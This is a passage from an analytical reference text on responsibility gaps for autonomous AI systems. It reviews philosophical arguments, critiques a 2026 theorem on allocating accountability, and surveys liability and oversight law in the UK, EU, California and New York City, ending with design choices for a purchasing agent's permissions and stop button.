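With ordinary machines, he argues, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle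 explodes.

This arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use, because they change the rules they act on and their manufacturer cannot describe in a manual what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also can't promise to remove such errors, since the lift learns by trial and error.

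Neither the operator nor the manufacturer had enough control to deserve blame, and Matthias doesn't suggest blaming the lift. He thinks modern societies will not give up machines like this, so they have to find some way to address the gap in responsibility in both morality and law.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody had control". He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts go wrong, but dismisses this because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. Yet people often assign blame on the basis of such knowledge. A restaurant that leaves chicken in the sun can't predict which customer will fall ill, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Matthias also allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, though it may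 be the main one for the executive.

The argument also relies on the system learning during use, but the model inside the purchasing agent may not have changed since the firm installed it. Its behaviour is hard to predict mainly because it is used in so many different situations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that responsibility gaps don't require learning machines. Large bureaucracies produced them long before AI, because many people each contributed a little to a bad result and none contributed enough to deserve the blame.

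### Four things that can be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four different problems. The examples in the table apply their distinctions to purchasing.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone who built or used the agent has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people around them | The head of purchasing can't tell a colleague why the agent chose the part |
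| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to a public forum | A city council uses the agent, and only a private contractor knows how it works |
| Active responsibility | Someone who regards preventing the harm as their job and is able to do it | The developer leaves useless orders to the customer, who leaves them to the developer |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. The other gaps can exist even when it is obvious who is to blame, and they have different remedies. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient how the system reached it, and a new liability rule would not change that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules alone will be enough.

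*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a similar classification from a European Commission report on self-driving cars. It separates a compensation gap, in which nobody pays damages, from an accountability gap, in which nobody gives a public account of the harm. The law has done much more about compensation gaps.

### Replies that there is no gap, or a harmless one

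The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if some human is responsible for what the machine did. If no human is responsible and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, the demand to blame somebody is unjustified, so there is still no gap.

This works against a narrow notion of blame, but a victim may want other things, such as an explanation. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard himself treats demanding answers as one way people locate responsibility. On that view, it is reasonable to ask the head of purchasing why this happened before anyone knows whether they did something wrong.

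*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that responsibility can't be only a matter of knowledge and control. People often act on poor information or out of habit, and others still hold them responsible. But the paper says Tigard doesn't explain what justifies holding them responsible. It argues that doing so trains people to become more responsible, which would also be a reason to keep asking developers for answers.

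Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps do much harm, though he doesn't deny that they exist. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. The engineer could not control or predict what the vehicle would do, but nobody would excuse the engineer for that reason. He concludes that gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who worry about them to say exactly when that happens.

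A responsibility gap does not cover carelessness, so others may blame a careless company, punish it and make it pay. This answers the common fear that companies will stop taking care once they can no longer be responsible for their machines. Königs adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they don't deserve blame.

Königs gives a similar reply about autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow had argued that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for each death. Königs answers that armies show respect for civilians mainly by not killing them. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, he would not give up the lives it would save because of what it symbolises.

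Königs's argument is persuasive as long as people can agree on what counts as careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection to an earlier, similar proposal. Builders know roughly what reasonable care for a bridge involves, but people disagree about what it involves for AI. The head of purchasing gave the agent a spending limit and a general instruction. Some would call that prudent and others reckless, and until there is an accepted standard, the head of purchasing can't be sure which side of Königs's line the order falls on. Königs also sets aside cases in which many people contribute to an outcome, as they did here.

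In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that harm caused by an autonomous machine is either nobody's fault or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the discussion should focus on whether the machine's level of risk was acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two, with one part about knowledge and the other about control.

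Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. During the pandemic, doctors had to decide which patients got a ventilator, and whatever they chose, they failed somebody. Danaher thinks it could be a benefit if a machine made some of these choices and nobody had to bear the guilt. His argument covers only tragic choices, so a firm could not use it to excuse buying useless parts.

The opposite view is that AI makes too many people responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation. The answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

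With a self-driving lorry, the same test may pick out software engineers, testers, regulators and the person in the cab. Kiener admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and many philosophers would say that the blameless driver has nothing to answer for. But the test fits what people tend to expect after an accident, and it doesn't require calculating how much each person foresaw. In practice, though, when many people owe an explanation, each can wait for someone else to give it.

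### A theorem about loops of people and agents

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga presented a mathematical proof in *The Accountability Horizon* that nobody can fully allocate responsibility within some groups of people and highly autonomous agents. They say that audits and oversight boards can't help, and that transparency can help only by making the agents less autonomous in the theorem's sense.

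They treat accountability as something to divide into shares, which is closer to what this reference calls responsibility than to Bovens's duty to answer to a forum. For a given outcome, let rᵢ be the share that party i bears, and cᵢ the size of its causal effect. Let fᵢ be its foresight, meaning the probability it would give the outcome in light of its own action and what it knows. A fair allocation has to satisfy four axioms:

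| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who affected the outcome bear a share | If rᵢ > 0, then cᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share is larger than their foresight | rᵢ ≤ fᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share is more than trivial | rᵢ ≥ τ for some i, with τ > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σ rᵢ = 1 |

The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents influence one another. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes orders, a second agent ranks them, and the manager picks from the ranking. The three form a loop if the manager's choices affect what the purchasing agent proposes next.

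An agent's executive autonomy, X, is the probability that it does something its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy, E, is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that would remain for someone who knew everything the supervisor believes. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two and call the lowest product among the agents in such loops the minimum compound autonomy, written here as λ.

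If the smallest loop has n members, the theorem says that no allocation satisfies all four axioms when:

λ > 1 − 1/n

The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of the loop do. By attributability, everyone outside the loop has a share of zero.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − λ. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − λ either, so the n shares add up to at most n(1 − λ).
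3. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. But if λ is above 1 − 1/n, then n(1 − λ) is less than 1.

The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. For the firm's loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If λ is 0.8, each party can bear at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Together they can bear at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so no one bears the remaining 0.4.

The algebra is correct. Everything depends on the cap in the second step, which comes from an argument about how well one member of the loop can predict another. With probability 1 − X, an agent follows a policy aligned with its supervisor's, and the others can predict it. With probability X it acts on its own, and then they can predict it only to the extent that they share its beliefs, which is 1 − E. Adding the two gives:

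(1 − X) + X(1 − E) = 1 − XE

### Foreseeing what nobody can predict

This calculation assumes that people without information about an agent's choice have no chance of predicting it. But someone who knows nothing about a coin toss still guesses it correctly half the time. If an outcome is nearly certain, people can foresee it without any inside knowledge.

Suppose the purchasing agent places 300 orders a year for reasons that nobody else can see, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being useless. The manager can't say which orders will be bad. The probability that at least one of them will be is:

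1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Everyone in the loop can work this out, so everyone's foresight is about 0.95, although the theorem implies a maximum of 0.2. If each of the three bears a third of the responsibility for buying useless stock that year, all four axioms hold as long as τ is at most a third.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's own appendix contains the missing term. For two parties, it derives a bound that amounts to:

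foresight ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

The base rate is how likely the outcome is anyway, and the information term measures how far a party's knowledge shifts that probability. If the parties know nothing, the information term is zero, but the base rate may still be 0.95. The paper drops the base rate before stating the cap of 1 − λ, and nothing in the proof justifies this. A limit on information restricts how much the parties can improve on the base rate, but it doesn't restrict the probability itself.

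One could repair the theorem by restricting it to rare outcomes. With three parties, no information and a base rate of 5 per cent, the shares could add up to at most 0.15, well short of 1. The conclusion would then follow from the axioms, but it would no longer be very relevant to AI.

### One driver and a one-in-six risk

Suppose a driver takes a wet bend too fast, knowing there is a one-in-six chance of skidding into a shop window, and skids into it. Nobody else contributed, so completeness requires the driver to bear all the responsibility. But the foreseeability bound limits the driver's share to at most 1/6, which leaves five sixths unassigned. This gap arises even though the case involves no AI agent and no loop.

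Hardly anyone would accept this about the driver, so it is a reason to reject the axioms. It also contradicts the other half of the paper's result, that a full allocation always exists below the threshold and in systems without loops. The proof of that half assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga base this assumption on a legal test of causation, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The driver's speed easily passes that test, but passing it doesn't make the crash any more probable in advance.

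The bound gives a driver who skids and crashes a sixth of the responsibility for the crash. A defender of the bound might say that chance shouldn't affect blame, so this driver is no worse than one who takes the same risk and gets home safely. Many philosophers find that plausible, but they would hold both drivers fully responsible for taking the risk.

Negligence law also uses foreseeability differently. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that kind. If so, the defendant normally owes compensation for all the harm, even if it had seemed fairly unlikely.

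### Shares that add up to more than one

Under completeness, responsibility is a fixed total, so a larger share for one person means less for the others. The law often doesn't divide responsibility this way. Under joint and several liability, each of several wrongdoers is liable to the victim for the whole loss. If three companies are jointly and severally liable for 8,000 euros, the victim can demand all of it from any one of them but can collect it only once. The company that pays can then ask the other two to contribute.

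Measured by what each owes the victim, the shares add up to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Tibebu and Shemtaga correctly cite joint and several liability as evidence that the law rejects partial allocation, but the rule doesn't fit their axiom. They also cite it as a precedent for the collective arrangements they think highly autonomous systems will need, though courts have long used it for ordinary accidents.

The English courts tried the alternative in *Barker v Corus* (2006), a case about workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable only for its share of the risk. If an employer had gone bankrupt, its share went unpaid and the victim's family bore the loss. That unpaid share is much like the 0.4 that belongs to nobody. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma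 within three months.

One person's explanation doesn't reduce what another person has to explain. If the head of purchasing gives a full account of the spending limit, the developer still has just as much to explain about the missing check for obsolete parts.

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version of completeness, in which the shares need only reach some level γ below 1. The threshold becomes 1 − γ/n, which is 0.8 for three parties and γ = 0.6, so the firm's loop would just pass. They object that this leaves some responsibility unassigned, but that follows only if responsibility comes in a fixed quantity.

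The formula also has an odd consequence for large groups. Each extra member of the loop can bear another 1 − λ, so the firm could remove its deficit by routing every order past two more clerks (5 × 0.2 = 1). Experience with large bureaucracies gives reason to doubt that adding clerks makes responsibility easier to assign.

### What 3,000 simulated cases can confirm

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 computer-generated groups with random levels of autonomy and random links between members. In every group with a mixed loop, the unassigned share was zero below the threshold and positive above it.

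The simulations had to agree with the proof, because the program calculated the unassigned share from the proof's own formula, 1 − n(1 − λ), which is positive exactly when λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. They confirm that the program does the algebra correctly, but they can't confirm the cap on foresight, because the program never works out what probability anyone in the group would have given to an outcome. The paper does say that the experiments check only internal consistency and that someone still has to measure autonomy in real systems.

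Tibebu and Shemtaga's worked examples are also imaginary, and all of them are on the safe side of the 0.667 threshold. A hospital system with three AI agents has a λ of 0.175, and a group of trading agents has a λ of 0.621. The trading system crosses the threshold only after they increase its autonomy.

It is hard to think of a real system in which λ would reach 0.8. Executive autonomy would also have to be at least 0.8, which means the agent's supervisor would not approve at least four out of five of its actions. A firm that kept such an agent running would almost certainly be careless, and carelessness, as Königs argues, gives people someone to blame.

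The theorem therefore gives a company no reason to believe that its system has made a full allocation impossible, though this doesn't prove that one is always possible.

### How the law names someone in advance

The law mostly avoids the problem by deciding who will be responsible before anything goes wrong. Strict liability makes a party pay for certain kinds of harm whether or not it was at fault. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer must compensate the victim of an employee's careless driving on the job. Neither requires the party that pays to have foreseen the particular accident.

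The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns the roles in unusual detail. Before a car can legally drive itself on British roads, a company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, has to become its "authorised self-driving entity" and show that it has the money and competence to meet its obligations. That company then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but still has to insure it and take over when the car signals them to. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for the journey.

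In Matthias's example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio and loses it in a sandstorm because the signals take 20 minutes. The technician had too little control to be responsible. The user-in-charge is in a similar position, and the Act is likewise based on the view that it would be unfair to blame that person for the car's driving. Responsibility falls instead on the self-driving entity, which volunteered for the role and can include the risk in the car's price. Victims don't have to wait for that company to pay, because under a 2018 Act the car's insurer pays them first and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The government says it aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

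California's more modest law, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the crudest version of the responsibility gap in court, but it doesn't make anyone liable who wouldn't otherwise have been. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. A Californian court could therefore accept much of Matthias's argument about the lift if the manufacturer argued that the harm was unforeseeable, rather than that the lift acted autonomously.

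The EU's new Product Liability Directive leaves less room for this. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries and certain other damage that a defective product causes. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its release, so the change that Matthias thought would free the manufacturer from responsibility may count against the manufacturer. Companies that are liable for the same damage are liable jointly and severally.

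Some harm will still go uncompensated. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, though courts can presume this in some circumstances. A manufacturer can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury and damage to their own property or data. The purchasing firm would therefore have to rely on its contract to recover 8,000 euros from the agent's developer.

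A Canadian case shows that existing law can sometimes hold someone accountable without a special statute. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

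In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

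The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement. It therefore didn't need vicarious liability, which normally requires another person, not a chatbot, to have committed the wrong. This approach is convenient when a company puts software in front of its customers. It works less well when a firm's agent hires an outside agent, because the firm can then plausibly say that the mistake was in someone else's system.

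### Payment without an explanation

The tribunal also noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt got his money, but the tribunal didn't say why the chatbot gave him the wrong answer or whether it had told other customers the same thing.

This is a common result of making compensation easier. When claimants don't have to prove fault, they and the judge have less reason to find out who made the mistake. A company may prefer to settle early, often without admitting anything, and its insurer may treat the payment as a routine cost. In Danaher's terms, the law closes the compensation gap but may not narrow the accountability gap.

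Some of these laws are meant to obtain explanations. Under the EU directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer might still prefer to pay compensation rather than disclose the evidence. Under the UK Act, self-driving companies commit a crime if they give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it has required.

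The UK Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles in order to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Air accident investigators work on the same principle, partly because people speak more freely to someone who isn't trying to punish them. An inspector may therefore learn more about a crash than a court would, but someone else has to decide what should happen to those responsible.

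## What happened when rules left their key terms open

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires a company to be named as responsible for a self-driving car before the car reaches the road. New York City and the EU left more to be decided later. New York City requires employers to audit certain hiring software, but in practice each employer decides whether its software is covered. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the standards bodies responsible for the technical detail had not finished it when the requirement was originally due to apply.

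### Who counts as covered in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

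According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Almost any ranking of applicants assists a decision, so the law's scope depends heavily on the meaning of "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) therefore issued rules that narrowed the phrase to three situations, in which an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

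Suppose four employers buy the same ranking software:

| How the employer uses the ranking | Covered? |
|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below tenth place and considers nothing else | Yes |
| The ranking counts for 40 per cent, the interview for 30 and experience for 30 | Yes |
| The ranking and the interview count for 35 per cent each, and experience for 30 | No, if the ranking never overrules anyone |
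| A recruiter chooses a candidate, and a manager drops her because of her low ranking | Yes |

An applicant can't tell the second employer from the third. They differ by five percentage points in a weighting that only the employer knows, and many hiring managers have never put numbers on their criteria.

Nobody has to confirm an employer's view that the law does not cover it, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law offers no formal way to challenge that view. Applicants can't sue under the law, and the city keeps no central collection of audits. Enforcement relies on complaints, but an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to complain.

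Employers also had a reason to prefer the narrow reading. The audits report impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer that posts a bad result may therefore supply evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

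### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City, and those employers had posted 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

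The researchers then wrote to the employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude from these numbers that violations were widespread, because an employer may have no audit on its website for several reasons. It may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way that the rules don't cover. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have posted the report where a student couldn't find it in half an hour. It may also have broken the law, either because it didn't know about it or because it commissioned an audit and hid the result. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

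The number of employers that should have posted an audit is unknown. The 18 audits would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 9 per cent if 200 did. The sample also came largely from employers of Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. And because the students didn't submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

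Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did post were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers may have published mainly favourable results, though Wright and colleagues can't prove it. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit that had two ratios below 0.8. Another posted its audit under a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool.

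Even employers that accepted that the rules covered them had room to choose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

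The department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. The Comptroller said this was because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, a simpler explanation than that the rules were too vague for two assessors to apply alike. The comparison covers only companies that had posted something to review, so it can't show how many others had wrongly decided that they were exempt.

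The DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Interviews could matter more than better reviews of published audits, because an inspector can ask a hiring manager how much the tool's ranking counts in a decision. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

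Wright and colleagues suggest changing the definition instead, to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. An outsider could check much more easily whether a system meets this definition. It would also cover an employer that buys a ranking and ignores it, and would remove one incentive for employers to rely less on software.

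### How Europe passed on the meaning of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what human overseers must be able to do, including overriding an output and stopping the system. It doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or how to test whether an overseer is paying attention. For such details, the Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

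Companies don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong reason to. If a system meets a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request to the standards bodies applies this "presumption of conformity" to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include human oversight. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that its system complies.

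A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials cite a standard only after checking that it accurately reflects the law.

This is close to the layered approach that Sun and colleagues recommend. Manheim and Homewood are uneasy about how the EU has used it, because the AI Act assumes that oversight works and leaves standards bodies to define oversight in a way that makes this true. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

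The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is more concrete than that warning might suggest. Its table of contents, published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body, divides oversight into three types of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. The purchasing firm's arrangement for the 02:14 order was the second type. The draft also has sections on the time available to react, on overload, and on what to do when it isn't technically possible for people to intervene in real time.

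The section on functional requirements is probably the most useful for engineers. It treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state as separate functions. The manager would have needed the function for reversing an output to undo the 02:14 order. Another section covers testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. How well the scheme works will depend largely on how companies match measures to risks, because a review the next morning counts as oversight but can't stop an order at night.

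### What slipped

The standards for the Act were due by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, but the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, then expected to adopt them in 2026. A single draft originally covered oversight, logging and transparency. A comment period on that draft closed in November 2024, according to a record from ISS, the Serbian standards body. By March 2026 the plan had a separate part for transparency and oversight, and in May oversight got its own part.

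CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 12 February 2025 as the due date for sending its logging part to public enquiry, when national standards bodies and others comment on a draft. CEN sent it on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late.

Some of the delay probably came from dividing the work again after it had begun. CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a set of training slides, explains that the Commission's request fixes the list of standards and that committees must justify splitting one. The process also has many stages, and national bodies can object at each. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional measure to speed it up. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well at the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

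Most of the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising companies and assessing their systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates, which are 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

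### What a developer can rely on in December 2026

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as in force from 14 October, after the Commission cited it. But it doesn't specify what a stop button has to do. *EN 18286 supporting compliance AI Act*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, links it mainly to Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work.

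The enquiry on the oversight draft closed on 7 October 2026. Before anyone can rely on the presumption for Article 14, CEN and CENELEC have to publish a final version and the Commission has to check and cite it. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the oversight standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around August 2027, about four months before the first deadline. That is a guess from a single precedent, and a negative enquiry would easily use up those four months.

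Until then, a developer can buy the draft and build to it, though the final version may differ. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. An international draft, listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), also gives guidance on overseeing AI systems. These may help a developer choose a sensible design, but none creates a presumption of conformity.

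Because of the delay, some systems that companies launch before December 2027 may never have to meet the oversight standard. Article 111 of the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Choosing a reading and waiting for one

New York's problem was mainly that employers applied the test first, usually without anyone checking, and that the test depends on facts only they have. The DCWP's three situations define the key term fairly precisely, and an inspector with access to an employer's files could often apply them. The SCHUFA case depended on a similar idea, but a court decided the question after hearing from both sides.

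Companies had less to gain from interpreting Article 14 of the EU AI Act in their own favor, because the official interpretation was due before they had to comply. They had good reason to wait for it, since a developer that built an oversight system in 2025 might have had to rebuild it a year later. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies miss their deadline, but in 2026 lawmakers chose to postpone the compliance dates.

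Waiting also gives much influence to whoever writes the standard. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI standards committee. If that committee decides how quickly a person must be able to stop a system, it will be deciding how much risk is acceptable as well as settling a technical question.

Europe could still repeat New York's mistake. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that a system in a high-risk field isn't high-risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions, much as a New York employer can decide that its software doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. Unlike the employer, the provider must document its assessment and show it to regulators on request. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

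### Whether an early definition would have been worse

Some would say that both governments were right not to define their terms sooner. If the EU had defined human oversight in detail when it passed the Act in 2024, it might well have required a person to approve each output. This was commonly considered good practice, but companies could have complied by approving outputs reflexively, which later research on agents gives reason to worry about. Thousands of companies would then have built approval screens, and their investment would have made the rule harder to change. A draft that includes plans for overload and tests for automation bias may justify the delay.

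The DCWP's 2023 rules in New York also offer some support for this argument. They refer to a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, classification or ranking. This term suits software that sorts CVs, but its application is less clear for an AI agent that interviews applicants, as Luna did in San Francisco, and writes a page of impressions about each. An employer could argue that a page of prose is not a simplified output, although the agent may influence the decision far more than a ranking would.

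The argument is convincing against putting a detailed definition in a statute, which can take years to amend, but weaker against a provisional definition with a date for its replacement. CEN and CENELEC did something similar when they agreed to publish standards first and deal with comments in the next version. If they had done so in early 2025, developers would have had a flawed text to build to and criticise, and regulators could have learned from what went wrong. However, the next version might never come, or might come after everyone has built to the first. A provisional text would therefore need an expiry date, and companies would need to know from the start that meeting it would protect them only until then.

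## Design decisions that commit a system to one reading

A firm that wants its purchasing agent running by January can't wait for a standard, even a provisional one. Its engineers will build a permission token, a stop button, an approval screen, a log and a field for the agent's owner. Each of these depends on some definition of authority, intervention or accountability, even if nobody deliberately chose it. The firm may not learn which definition it has used until a regulator or court applies a different one.

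### Five components of the purchasing agent

The payment service treats authority as access, accepting any order within the limit if the agent presents a valid token. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, object to the same shortcut in coding agents, where credentials establish which files an agent can change but not which changes the task permits. If a court later asks what the firm wanted the agent to buy, the token will be little help because it doesn't record a purpose. The firm could add a purpose to new tokens, but it could only guess at the purpose of the thousands of orders already placed with the old ones.

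In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. They want "action control" to cover the rest, with a check when the agent acts. A firm that had divided its tokens this way would have less to rebuild, but someone would still have to decide whether buying an obsolete part is a permitted action.

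The stop button ends the agent's process, so the engineers have defined intervention as halting. If the duty manager had pressed it at 02:16 on the night the agent ordered the obsolete part, the agent would have stopped but the parts would still have arrived. Pressing it might have made the order harder to cancel, if nobody else had the order reference and the login for the supplier's website. The problem is worse when the agent has sent an order but the supplier hasn't confirmed it, because nobody knows whether there is anything to cancel.

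If a regulator later decides that intervention includes reversing what the agent has done, the firm will need a cancel function for every supplier and may need new contracts with suppliers that don't accept cancellations. A separate problem arises if the filter agent and the pump agent share a login, because the firm then can't stop one without stopping the other. TechFinitive's *AI agents can make changes. They cannot own the consequences*, an opinion piece by the software founder Petr Svoboda, argues that a company must be able to stop one agent without suspending a person's account or the whole platform.

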